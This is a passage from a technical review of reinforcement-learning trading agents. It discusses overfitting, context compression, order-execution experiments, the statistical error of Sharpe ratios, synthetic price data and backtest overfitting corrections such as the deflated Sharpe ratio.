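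Some evidence suggests that value errors matter in practice. Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Offline Policy is Not Trustworthy*, argue that trading agents tend to memorise the most profitable trades in a fixed dataset. In their tests on Chinese stocks, the value network of StockFormer, an earlier trading agent, predicted higher future rewards than the agent actually received. Yuan and colleagues trained their own agent's value network more cautiously, by taking the worst outcome across several altered versions of the next day's prices. The estimates became more accurate, and the agent's cumulative return rose by 9.5%. Memorisation could explain the overestimates, but so could a change in the market between the training and test years.

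Theorem 2 covers a learner that does know φ and can also draw as many new market transitions as it likes from each latent context. Such a learner reaches the same accuracy with a number of samples of order

D = O( |X|² log(|X|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) )

where |X| is the number of latent contexts and O means "at most some constant times". The method is to count how often each latent context follows each other one, use the frequencies as probabilities, and calculate the best policy from them.

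If 10 billion contexts reduce to 100 latent ones and γ is 0.99, this expression is about 10,000 times smaller than the one in Theorem 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. It still comes to about a trillion samples for an error of 1, on a scale where values can reach 100. The theorems therefore support compressing the context, but a developer cannot use them to work out how many years of prices to collect. They also assume that φ is known and that new transitions can be sampled on demand, neither of which is true of a real market.

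### Compressing the context

Developers don't know φ, so Zhang and colleagues train an encoder to approximate it. The encoder is a network that turns the context into a few numbers, which the policy receives instead of the full context.

The simplest way to do this is with a bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues forced the context through a layer with only two outputs, the right number for α and σ, and trained the whole network on rewards as usual. The bottleneck failed, as the table shows. CASH and CATE are their own methods. Each cell gives the training score followed by the score on new data.

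| Training samples | Bottleneck | CATE | CASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 / 0.41 | 2.03 / 1.60 | 2.16 / 1.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 1.77 / 1.73 | 1.83 / 1.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.71 / 1.70 | 1.80 / 1.80 |

With the two larger datasets, the bottleneck agent did no better than selling evenly, even in training, so it had no generalisation gap because it had learned nothing. With 1,000 samples, its scores varied so much between seeds that perhaps one run in five learned something. Zhang and colleagues report that training was highly unstable. This is probably because rewards give the encoder very little information. They depend on the random draws and on a policy that is still changing, and the encoder is never trained directly to output drift and volatility. A narrow layer could also still allow memorisation in principle, since two decimal numbers can give each of 1,000 samples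 its own code.

CASH (context aggregation with hand-crafted statistics) first trains the encoder to predict chosen statistics from the current context. In the artificial market, these are estimates of the drift and volatility. For real markets, Zhang and colleagues chose eight statistics of future prices and of the spread (the difference between the best buying and selling prices), including how far the average future price will lie above the current one and how much the price will fluctuate. The developers then freeze the encoder and train the policy on its predictions.

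The statistics have to be predictable as well as useful. Knowing the exact minute when the price will peak would be most useful, but an encoder could learn it only by memorising the training data. The general direction of prices and their volatility are less informative but more likely to follow the same patterns in new data.

CATE (context aggregation with end-to-end training) is for cases where nobody knows which statistics to choose. It adds a second encoder, which observes what happened after each moment in the record. The algorithm trains both encoders and the policy together, aiming to make the encoders' outputs similar and to have the policy earn high rewards from either encoder's output. The similarity requirement discourages the second encoder from passing on details of the future that the first cannot predict. After training, the policy uses only the first encoder, because the future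 is no longer available. The artificial market used a simpler form of CATE, in which the encoder's two numbers had to be enough to predict the coming price sequence.

With 1,000 samples, the plain agent had a gap of 2.63 and scored 1.41 on new data. CASH had a gap of 0.20 and scored 1.96, while CATE scored 1.60. With 100,000 samples, the plain agent scored 1.83, slightly ahead of both, so compression helps when data is scarce and may slightly lower the score when data is plentiful. Small differences between the rows mean little, because CASH scored higher on new data with 1,000 samples than with 100,000, which is hard to explain except by chance or by differences between the evaluation sets.

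This test also favours CASH, because its designers knew that drift and volatility were the only two things worth estimating.

### One hundred Chinese stocks

In real markets, the relevant statistics are not known in advance, so the more demanding test used real order books, which list the outstanding offers to buy and sell a stock at stated prices. A trader can sell immediately at the best available prices with a market order, or set a price with a limit order, which may never be filled.

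Zhang and colleagues built a replay simulator from order books recorded every three seconds for the 100 most liquid stocks in mainland China's A-share market. The agent has 30 minutes to sell shares equal to 0.5% of the previous day's trading volume, and it places orders once a minute. They trained the agent on data from April to June 2022, used July for validation and tested it on August.

The score is a cost, so lower is better. It measures how far the agent's average selling price falls below the stock's average price over the 30 minutes, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). On a $1 million sale, a cost of 14 basis points is $1,400, and a negative cost means the agent sold above the average price. The main benchmark, TWAP, sells equal amounts at regular intervals.

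Zhang and colleagues tuned a DQN agent and a PPO agent, then added CASH or CATE to each. They also rebuilt six agents from earlier research. One, from a 2021 study by Fang and colleagues, learns by imitating a teacher that has access to future prices. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

| | Training cost | Cost in test month | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWAP | – | 14.10 | – |
| Momentum rule | – | 12.25 | – |
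| Fang and colleagues' agent | −4.91 | 11.87 | 16.78 |
| DQN | 2.04 | 5.92 | 3.89 |
| DQN with CASH | 2.23 | 3.43 | 1.20 |
| DQN with CATE | −2.88 | 0.01 | 2.88 |
| PPO | −0.95 | 2.76 | 3.71 |
| PPO with CASH | −4.65 | −4.58 | 0.07 |
| PPO with CATE | −5.04 | −4.91 | 0.13 |

Every learned agent did worse in the test month than in training, but all had a lower average cost than TWAP. The other five earlier agents cost between 9.1 and 12.7 basis points, with gaps of 2.1 to 6.8 basis points between training and test. The plain PPO agent overfitted, doing 3.7 basis points worse than in training, but it still beat TWAP by more than 11.

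Some of that lead probably doesn't come from predicting prices. In a comparison of designs, PPO agents that could use only market orders had costs about 7 basis points higher than agents that could choose both a price and a quantity. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether TWAP also sells with market orders, but its high cost suggests that it does. If so, much of the agents' advantage comes from being allowed to wait for a better price.

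A training signal that includes unpredictable details can lead to a large gap. Fang and colleagues' agent learned from a teacher whose decisions depend on future prices that the agent cannot know, and its gap was by far the largest. Its training costs also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 basis points. The kind of compression matters as well. Zhang and colleagues replaced CASH's eight predictions of the market's future with eight numbers that summarise its current state, produced by principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data varies most. PPO's test cost was then 0.94, better than plain PPO but much worse than with CASH.

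Less memorisation explains only part of the improvement from CASH and CATE. With CASH, PPO's cost in the test month fell by 7.3 basis points, from 2.76 to −4.58. About half of that came from a smaller gap between training and test costs, and the other half from a lower training cost, which fell from −0.95 to −4.65. In the artificial market, compression had lowered the training score, as one would expect if it prevents memorisation. Here it helped the agent even on the training data, so the plain agent had both overfitted and failed to learn useful patterns in that data. For DQN with CATE, the lower training cost accounts for most of the improvement.

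Some of the gap in this experiment could come from a change in the market between spring and August, as well as from overfitting. PPO with CASH and CATE had tiny gaps, which suggests that any such change was small, at least for policies that use a few broad statistics. Plain PPO's cost had also risen from −0.95 to 2.11 by July, the first month after training.

However, a single test month is weak evidence. The standard deviation for PPO with CATE was only 0.3 basis points, but that measures variation in training, and all five seeds were tested on the same August. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 2021 data, training on June, validating on July and testing on August. TWAP cost 13.12 basis points, plain PPO 3.27, PPO with CASH −3.85 and PPO with CATE −4.30. This makes it less likely that the first result came from a lucky month, but two Augusts are still a small sample of market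 conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also doubled the training period to six months, or about 3 million samples. Plain DQN's test cost rose slightly, from 5.92 to 6.24, while its gap shrank from 3.89 to 3.63. They conclude that more data alone does not fix overfitting. But the changes are much smaller than the standard deviations of 2.5 to 3.3 basis points, so the experiment could not have detected a modest benefit. In the artificial market, it took a hundred times more data to close the gap.

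In a last test, on Bitcoin futures, the agents bet on rising or falling prices every 15 minutes for about five weeks in autumn 2021. Plain DQN lost money, while the versions with CASH and CATE made money and had reported daily Sharpe ratios of about 2.6. In a market that trades every day, that is equivalent to an annual ratio of about 49. Annual ratios above 3 are rare in practice, so the figure probably reflects an error in the calculation or an unrealistic simulator.

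### When the agent does not memorise

In later work on trade execution, learned agents have not always beaten selling at an even pace. Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, trained agents to sell Bitcoin within 50 minutes, using order books from six days in January 2023, and tested them on five later days. They repeated the training 100 times. On average, no type of agent beat even-paced selling (TWAP), which cost 0.39 basis points, or selling everything at once, which cost 0.21. Their simulator penalises late sales, which makes selling at once hard to beat.

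The clearest failure was unstable training. In 11 of its 100 runs, the basic agent, a variant of DQN, sold nothing in any of 500 test episodes until the simulator forced it to. In a matched set of runs, such collapses fell from 12 in 100 to none when Ardaiz and colleagues gradually reduced the agent's random exploration during training. An agent that had memorised its training prices would instead sell at moments that resembled past peaks.

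Heavy repetition does not always lead to memorisation. Lin and colleagues trained their agents repeatedly on the same six years of prices. The agents still typically scored lower on those years, by the measure they were trained to maximise, than a random selection of 15 stocks bought once and held.

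## How much history would be enough, and can it be invented?

In Zhang and colleagues' artificial market, the generalisation gap almost vanished once the agent had trained on 100,000 price sequences. A real market has only one history, and the length needed depends on what a developer wants to learn from it. Even testing whether one fixed strategy makes money takes many years of data.

### The error of a Sharpe ratio

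A Sharpe ratio calculated from past returns is an estimate, because the same strategy would have had a different ratio if its luck had been different. The standard error is the typical size of such differences. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked it out for several kinds of return series. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives this approximation:

standard error ≈ √( (1 − ζγ₁ + ¼(γ₂ + 2)ζ²) / n )

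Here *n* is the number of periods and ζ is the Sharpe ratio per period. The skewness γ₁ is negative when extreme losses are larger or more common than extreme gains, and the excess kurtosis γ₂ measures how much heavier the tails are than a normal distribution's.

With daily data, ζ is so small that nearly everything except the 1 drops out. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is only 0.03 per day. Even a skewness of −0.6 and an excess kurtosis of 16 would then raise the standard error by only about 1%. What remains is 1/√n for the daily ratio. Multiplying by √252 converts it to a yearly ratio, and for a record of *Y* years the result is

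standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio ≈ 1/√Y

Suppose a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, a little better than buy-and-hold achieved on most of the stock lists in the FINSABER tests. By the usual standard, an estimate differs clearly from zero if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away. With *Y* years of data, an estimate of 0.5 reaches that threshold when 0.5 × √*Y* = 1.96, which takes about 15 years. But the estimate is as likely to come out below 0.5 as above it, so after 15 years it will still miss the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the strategy's skill requires about 31 years of data.

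Real data give similar results. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* lists the Sharpe ratios of four well-known sources of return in US stocks, each with a standard error of 0.10, which corresponds to about a century of data. The market as a whole has a ratio of 0.64, more than six standard errors above zero. But the ratio for buying small companies and shorting large ones is 0.14, which a century of data can't clearly distinguish from zero (p = 0.09).

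The amount of history needed to show that a strategy beats a benchmark depends on how correlated their returns are. If the correlation is ρ, the standard error of the difference between their yearly Sharpe ratios is roughly √(2(1 − ρ)/Y) with Y years of data. At a correlation of 0.9, a true Sharpe ratio advantage of 0.2 takes about 19 years to reach the threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

Strategies with very high Sharpe ratios need much less data. A true ratio of 3 can be distinguished from zero with about five months of data. Agents that place many small, nearly independent bets a day can reach such ratios, so short records can be enough for high-frequency trading or trade execution. They are not enough for an agent that decides once a day how much of a stock index to own.

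The rule also assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next. Lo warns that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 does not generally give a correct yearly ratio. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) also questions the square-root rule when successive returns are correlated. It shows that if returns are independent and normally distributed, the estimated Sharpe ratio exactly follows a rescaled Student's t-distribution. Using the exact distribution matters mainly for short samples.

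### Finer data do not help with the average return

An agent that decides whether to hold a stock needs, above all, an accurate estimate of the stock's average return, or drift. With Y years of data, the standard error of the average yearly return is the yearly volatility divided by √Y. The table shows how slowly this error shrinks for an index with a yearly volatility of 16%.

| Years of data | Standard error of yearly Sharpe ratio | Standard error of average yearly return |
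|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 16 points |
| 2 | 0.71 | 11.3 points |
| 6 | 0.41 | 6.5 points |
| 25 | 0.20 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.6 points |

The training record in the Taiwanese study by Lin and colleagues is six years long. If an index gained 8% a year over six years, its true drift could easily be 0% or 16%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 256 years of data.

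Developers often hope to escape this by using hourly or minute-by-minute prices. With logarithmic returns, it is easy to see why that fails. The return from Monday to Wednesday is the return from Monday to Tuesday plus the return from Tuesday to Wednesday, and Tuesday's price cancels out. Over a whole record, every price cancels except the first and the last:

average yearly return = ln(last price / first price) / Y

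Adding a million prices in between leaves this number unchanged.

Volatility is easier to estimate than expected return because every price movement during the period contains information about it. With *n* independent returns and constant volatility, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(2n). One year of daily prices gives the volatility to within about 4.5%, and one year of minute prices, in principle, to within about 0.2%. A single year is therefore enough to estimate a stock's risk fairly well, but it provides almost no information about the stock's expected return.

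### Choosing a policy from recorded traces

So far the strategy was fixed in advance, but a learning algorithm has to choose among many policies. The theory of decision problems with exogenous inputs gives bounds on how much data that takes. The bounds concern regret, which is the expected score of the best possible policy minus that of the policy the learner chose.

Liang and colleagues begin with a simple case that can be applied to an investor. Each round, a learner picks whichever of *A* options has the best average so far. It can then work out what every option would have earned, as a trader can from a price record. After *m* rounds, its expected regret in the next round is at most √(2σ² ln A / m), where σ measures how much the rewards vary. For ten strategies whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16%, the limit after 20 years of data is 7.7 percentage points a year. The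 actual loss may be smaller, but this limit is too high to reassure most investors.

Sinclair and colleagues treat the full problem, with many decisions in a row. The learner has *N* traces, each with *H* decisions, and each decision earns a reward between 0 and 1. It replays every policy on every trace and keeps the one with the highest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

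H √( 2 ln(2|Π|/δ) / N )

where |Π| is the number of policies it can choose from. The reasoning takes two steps. With enough traces, every policy's average lies close to its true expected score. In the worst case, the chosen policy looked better than it is by that margin and the best policy looked worse by the same margin, so the learner loses at most twice the margin.

With 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, about 2,100 traces keep the regret below 10% of the highest possible score. A million policies require only about 3,500 traces, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. For a neural network with 10,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, counting every setting of the weights as a separate policy raises the requirement to 44 million traces. Networks often generalise better than such counts suggest, so a network may need fewer traces than the theorem requires for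 its guarantee.

A tenth of the highest score is also a very loose target for a trader. If daily returns between −5% and +5% are rescaled to between 0 and 1, a tenth of the range is one percentage point a day.

### Learning from hindsight

The result for the best policy on record assumes that the learner can actually find that policy. Trial and error often fails to, partly because a good action followed by bad luck looks like a bad action. Sinclair and colleagues proposed hindsight learning to reduce this noise:

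1. The current policy plays through a recorded trace.
2. At each state it reaches, a planning program looks at the rest of the trace. For every available action, it calculates the highest score still obtainable after taking that action.
3. The algorithm trains a network on these scores, averaged over many traces.
4. The finished policy picks the action with the best average and never sees the future itself.

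Because every action faces the same recorded future, luck affects all of them together and largely cancels in the comparison.

In one test, a learner had to accept 60 of 100 job candidates arriving one at a time, each with one of four ability levels. After training on a single trace, hindsight learning scored 2.6% below the best possible policy, and Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, scored 3.7% below. With only five candidates, they scored 2.4% and 24.8% below. In a simulation of a cloud data centre with 80 servers, hindsight learning placed virtual machines so that about four fewer servers were switched on than under the usual rule of thumb, while PPO and a version of DQN did slightly worse than that rule.

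Hindsight learning overstates what the agent can achieve because its planner is given future prices. This does no harm if it overstates every action equally, but in trading it sometimes doesn't. Suppose an investor can lock money away at 0.1% a day or keep it free to trade a stock that rises or falls by 1% with equal probability. Nobody can predict the stock, so the freedom to trade it is worth nothing. But a planner given each day's move in advance would hold the stock only on days when it rises, earning 0.5% a day on average. An agent trained with hindsight learning would therefore keep the money free, and no amount of extra data would correct the mistake.

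Sinclair and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. They prove that it stays small in several resource problems, where the best current action depends little on exactly what comes next, but that in other problems the resulting loss can grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Their guarantee for hindsight learning consists of this bias plus a sampling term twice as large as the one for the best policy on record. So although the method makes better use of a limited record in practice, in theory it still needs many traces.

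### The best any learner can do

Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well any algorithm could possibly do. In their setting, the learner goes through *K* episodes of *H* decisions each, improving its policy as it goes, and its regret is added up over all the episodes. If it can observe the exogenous inputs, then for some problems its total regret must be at least of order

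H √(rK)

They also give an algorithm that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension *r* is the number of independent ways the input probabilities can affect rewards and the agent's next state. It is never more than the number of different inputs.

For an ordinary decision problem, this formula has the number of states times the number of actions in place of *r*. Knowing that the agent's trades don't affect prices therefore greatly reduces the data needed. But the loss per decision still shrinks only as √(r/K), so with *r* = 100, reducing it to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes around 10,000 episodes, ignoring constant factors. Wan and colleagues list finance among the "data-poor" fields.

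In January 2026, Liang and colleagues proved that a learner which never explores can also succeed when each input depends on the one before. Theirs counts how often each context follows each other context, treats those frequencies as the true probabilities, calculates the best policy and uses it in the next episode. Its total regret is at most of order

H² |Ξ| √K

where |Ξ| is the number of different contexts. Dividing by *K* gives the average regret per episode, which falls below *H*, the most anyone could lose, only once *K* exceeds H²|Ξ|². For an investor who makes 12 monthly decisions a year in a market with just ten possible conditions, that takes about 14,400 years, again without constants. The true requirement may be much lower, because this is an upper bound. But the theorem does not show that a short record is enough.

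### Why a market is close to a single trace

All these results depend on having many episodes that follow the same probabilities. Sinclair and colleagues assume independent traces from one fixed distribution, and Wan and colleagues assume in their main analysis that every input is an independent draw. A cloud operator comes fairly close to meeting these conditions because it receives a new set of requests every day.

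An investor can cut 20 years of prices into 20 one-year traces, but treating them as separate samples assumes that 2008 and 2021 were draws from the same process and that one year has little bearing on the next. Overlapping windows produce more traces but hardly any more information, because two one-year windows that start a day apart share all but one of their daily returns.

Adding more stocks also helps less than it would if they moved independently, because stocks tend to rise and fall together. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the average return of 500 stocks is about as uncertain as that of 3.3 independent ones, by the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of stocks and ρ is the correlation. More stocks help more when an agent bets on the differences between them, because the shared movement cancels out.

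A single long trace can replace many shorter ones if the events that matter recur often within it. One record was enough for hindsight learning because it contained 100 job candidates. A few months of order-book data likewise contain thousands of half-hour periods in which an agent can practise selling shares. But 20 years of stock prices give an agent only a handful of crashes and long rises to learn from. Older data would add more examples, but the market may have worked differently then.

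### Inventing more prices

If the historical record is too short, developers can try to generate more data. The simplest way is a block bootstrap. A program cuts the record into blocks of, say, 20 days, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them into new price paths. Calm days still tend to follow calm days within a block, but the order of larger events changes.

A second approach is to fit a statistical model with a few parameters, such as an average return and a rule for how volatility rises and falls, and then simulate data from it. Neural generators use a neural network instead of a fixed formula. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random numbers into price paths while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training the two against each other improves both.

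Such paths can make memorisation harder, because an agent trained on a new path in each episode can't benefit from recognising individual days. The reshuffled prices that Karzanov and colleagues used may have helped their agent in this way.

Synthetic paths cannot correct a misleading historical record. Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, prove this for a broad class of statistics that includes averages, variances and correlations. If the generator's value for a statistic differs from the true value by more than some tolerance, the probability that an estimate from the generated data lies within that tolerance of the truth approaches zero as the generator produces more data.

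For example, suppose a stock index has a true average return of 6% a year but averaged 12% over the historical record, and a generator reproduces the 12%. With a volatility of 16%, an average over ten synthetic years has a standard error of about 5 points, so it has a 24% chance of landing within 3 points of the true 6%. An average over 10,000 synthetic years has a standard error of 0.16 points and will almost certainly be close to 12%. An agent trained on those 10,000 years would reliably learn to expect twice the true return. Cetingoz and Lehalle mention a rule of thumb among bootstrap users to generate about as much data as the original sample contains.

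Their own generator shows which properties carry over. They fitted it to 3,020 days of returns on 433 US stocks, using GANs for the movements that stocks share and a simpler distribution for the rest. They then compared an equal-weight portfolio in the synthetic data, the training data and the 605 days that followed.

| | Synthetic data | Training record | Following 605 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return | 19.86% | 19.90% | 5.98% |
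| Yearly volatility | 18.53% | 18.50% | 17.97% |
| Daily loss exceeded on 1 day in 100 | 3.32% | 3.19% | 3.06% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.33 |

The generated data had about the same risk as the later period but three times its return. Cetingoz and Lehalle explain that the generated return matches the training record because the generator uses each stock's average return from that record. The later result could differ this much by chance, even if the market had not changed. The training record covers 12 years and the later period 2.4, so the difference between their Sharpe ratios, 0.75, has a standard error of about 0.7.

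In 95% of the synthetic samples, the Sharpe ratio lay between 0.70 and 1.61. That range accounts for chance variation in a 12-year sample but not for uncertainty about the average it is centred on, so a developer who treated it as a forecast would be overconfident.

An agent that buys some stocks and sells others short needs more from generated data than the right drift. Take two similar stocks, each with a volatility of 20%, and a correlation of 0.98 between them. The difference between their returns has a volatility of only 4%, so a small expected advantage of one over the other looks almost free of risk, and standard portfolio methods produce a large position. Generators usually learn by matching the overall pattern of returns, where such a small difference has little effect. Cetingoz and Lehalle show that the usual training goals favour the largest movements, even though errors in the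 smallest ones distort this kind of portfolio most.

Small errors can also build up over time. Sinclair and colleagues consider a learner that fits a model of the inputs and then calculates the best policy for that model. If the model's probabilities for the next input are wrong by at most ε, regret over H decisions can reach 2H²ε. With 250 daily decisions and an error of 0.1 percentage points, regret can reach 125, half of the highest possible score.

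### Taking the drift out

If the drift is the least reliable part of a simulated market, one remedy is to remove it. In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) developed a way to do this for hedging agents, which trade to offset the risk of contracts a bank has already sold. The S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years, so an agent trained on a simulator fitted to that period would learn to speculate as well as hedge, by owning stocks and selling insurance against a fall.

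Their method keeps the simulated paths but changes how much each one counts:

1. A simulator produces many paths, 100,000 in one of their experiments.
2. An agent with nothing to hedge trains on them and learns the best speculative strategy, given some dislike of risk.
3. The algorithm gives less weight to paths on which this speculator gained and more to paths on which it lost.
4. With these weights, no strategy has a positive expected profit after trading costs. The hedging agent trains on the weighted paths.

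In the simplest case, a stock rises 10% with probability 0.6 and falls 10% with probability 0.4, so its expected gain is 2%. Multiplying the first probability by 0.833 and the second by 1.25 makes both 0.5, which removes the expected gain without changing the possible price moves.

Buehler and colleagues then tested two hedging agents, one trained with the drift and one without, in markets whose probabilities differed slightly from those of the simulator. The agent trained with the drift did much worse than before, while the other agent's results hardly changed. The researchers chose shifts that would hurt an agent relying on the drift, so the test shows that the weakness exists but doesn't show how often it would matter.

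The method suits hedging because a hedger does not need the drift. An investor does, because there is no reason to own stocks in a market without drift, and an agent trained there would learn to stay in cash. A developer of an investing agent could give each synthetic path a different drift, drawn from the range consistent with the historical record. The agent would then have to find a policy that does reasonably well whether the true drift is 0% or 16%. It would become more cautious, but it would not learn which drift is correct.

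### Twenty-two months of a vine-copula agent

Gelissen and Yuan combined real prices with synthetic ones simulated from a vine copula in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026). A copula describes how several quantities move together, separately from how each behaves alone. A vine copula builds that description out of pairs, which makes it easier to fit for many assets. Their model covers three US stock indices, three Chinese stock funds and a gold fund, and neural networks adjust the strength of the link between each pair over time.

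The agent, a version of TD3 with a memory of the past 30 months, chooses a portfolio once a month. Gelissen and Yuan trained ten copies with different random seeds and averaged their portfolios. Each copy trained for 1,000 episodes, 621 from 100 synthetic paths and 379 from 61 historical ones, and then made a final pass through the historical paths.

The training record has only 114 months. A synthetic episode lasts 54 months, 30 to fill the agent's memory and 24 for decisions. Exactly 61 windows of that length fit into the record if a new one starts every month, so the historical paths are almost certainly overlapping pieces of it. Neighbouring windows would share 53 of their 54 months, and only two windows could fit without overlap.

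The synthetic paths add new combinations of returns, but no new information about each asset's true average return. The generator uses each asset's historical distribution to turn random draws into monthly returns. Gelissen and Yuan report, as a sign of quality, that the synthetic averages lie within 0.025 standard deviations of the historical ones. But a historical average over 114 months has a standard error of 0.094 standard deviations, almost four times as large, so synthetic averages that match the historical ones can still be far from the true ones. For the Chinese growth-stock fund ChiNext, the standard error is about 11 percentage points a year, more than the fund's average yearly return.

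Gelissen and Yuan also prove a bound on how much an agent loses by training on an imperfect vine model. One part of the bound grows as ε^(1/(2d − 1)), where ε is the error in the parameters that link the assets and *d* is the number of assets. With seven assets the exponent is 1/13, so halving this part requires an error 8,192 times smaller. If the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as is usual, that takes about 67 million times as much data. Errors in the individual assets' distributions, including the drift, go into a separate term, whose size the theorem takes as given.

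The test ran from July 2024 to June 2026. The table compares the main agent with versions trained on other mixtures and with an equal-weight portfolio.

| | Yearly growth | Sharpe ratio | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and historical data | 34.13% | 2.31 | 0.351 |
| Historical data only | 33.05% | 2.44 | 0.600 |
| Synthetic data, then a final historical pass | 32.26% | 1.94 | 0.354 |
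| Synthetic data only | 24.63% | 1.68 | 0.365 |
| Equal weight | 24.37% | 1.70 | 0 |

A Sharpe ratio of 2.31 is very high, but it comes from only 22 monthly returns. The monthly ratio is 0.67, large enough for the ζ² term in the error formula to matter. If we ignore skewness and kurtosis, the standard error is √((1 + 0.67²/2)/22), or 0.236 per month. Multiplying by √12 gives about 0.82 per year, so the 95% range for the annual ratio is roughly 0.7 to 3.9. The agent's portfolio very probably had a positive expected return under the conditions of those two years. The same is true of the equally weighted portfolio, which involves no learning and had a ratio of 1.70. Both ratios assume a risk-free rate of zero, and subtracting 3% a year would lower each by about 0.2.

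The agent scored 0.61 higher than equal weighting. The standard error of that difference depends on the correlation between the two portfolios, which Gelissen and Yuan do not report. It would be about 0.54 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.39 at 0.9. At those correlations, the advantage is between 1.1 and 1.6 standard errors, which luck could easily produce. At a correlation of 0.8, it would take about five and a half years of monthly returns for a true advantage of this size to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The agent's inputs were also chosen as the best of four sets compared on these same months, and picking the best of several trials tends to inflate the score.

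The comparison between training mixtures is no more conclusive. The agent trained only on historical prices had the higher Sharpe ratio, while the mixed agent's portfolio grew slightly faster. Gelissen and Yuan left out two of the 24 holding periods because those two had too few shared trading days. They also compared the agents by certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that a risk-averse investor would value as highly as the risky one. The mixed agent's certainty equivalent was higher over the remaining 22 periods (33.07% against 32.18%) but slightly lower over all 24 (30.38% against 30.51%). When they tested the mixed agent against the other three, they found no statistically significant differences after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

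The clearest effect of adding synthetic data to the historical data was a 41.5% drop in turnover, as one would expect if the agent reacted less to chance patterns in the historical record. At the study's trading cost of 0.1%, this saves about 0.3 percentage points a year.

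## Why do backtests promise more than they deliver?

Gelissen and Yuan chose among only four sets of inputs, but most developers try many combinations of random seeds, learning rates, reward formulas and stopping points, then report the one with the best backtest. The best of many scores is partly due to luck, even if every backtest was correct. A backtest can also give an agent information that nobody had at the time of the trade, an error known as leakage. Both problems raise the score without making the agent better at trading.

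### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a developer tests *N* independent strategies that have no skill at all, so the true Sharpe ratio of each is 0. On *Y* years of data, luck scatters their measured yearly ratios around 0 with a standard deviation σ of about 1/√Y. The highest of them will on average be about

σ × [ (1 − g) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)) ]

Here g is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

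For 100 strategies and one year of data, σ is 1, Z⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Z⁻¹(0.9963) is 2.68. The expected best is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. That would be an outstanding result for a real strategy, but here it comes entirely from luck. The table gives the expected best for other cases.

| Worthless strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
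| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

More data lowers these figures, but researchers must wait a year for another year of prices, and they may be able to run another thousand trials in an afternoon. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, point out that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors cannot tell how much of a result is luck. They also show that if past price movements tend to reverse, an overfitted strategy will lose money on average rather than break even.

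At least some of the strategies being tested usually have value, so picking the one with the best backtest tends to find a better strategy, but the backtest exaggerates how good it is. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of 100 strategies vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. After a one-year test, the winner would have an average measured ratio of about 2.6 and an average true ratio of about 0.2. After a ten-year test, the measured ratio would average about 1.1 and the true ratio about 0.5.

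The number of trials behind a backtest depends on how the developer selects the result. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtests of traders built on language models, gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. Running each one five times produces 60 results. A developer who picks the configuration with the best average chooses among 12 options, while one who picks the best single run chooses among 60. The record of trials should also include failed candidates, changes made after looking at the returns, and decisions about when to stop.

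Luck raises the best result less when trials resemble each other. If every pair of measured Sharpe ratios has a correlation of ρ, the expected highest ratio is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent trials. For 100 variants of one agent tested on one year of data, a correlation of 0.8 lowers it from 2.5 to 1.1.

### Deflating the Sharpe ratio

Two of the same researchers, Bailey and López de Prado, proposed a correction in 2014. Their deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winner with the expected best of *N* worthless strategies instead of with zero:

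deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (measured ratio − expected best) / standard error )

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The standard error is the one from the previous section, including its terms for skewness and heavy tails. The σ in the expected best is the spread of the ratios across the trials, so the developer needs the results of every trial to calculate it.

Suppose the best of 100 independent trials has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, with a standard error of 0.45. If this had been the only trial, the ratio would be 3.4 standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence of skill. But the expected best of 100 strategies with a true ratio of zero is 1.13, and 1.5 is only 0.8 standard errors above that. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which converts this gap into a probability, is 0.79, below the usual threshold of 0.95. The best trial would have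 needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to pass.

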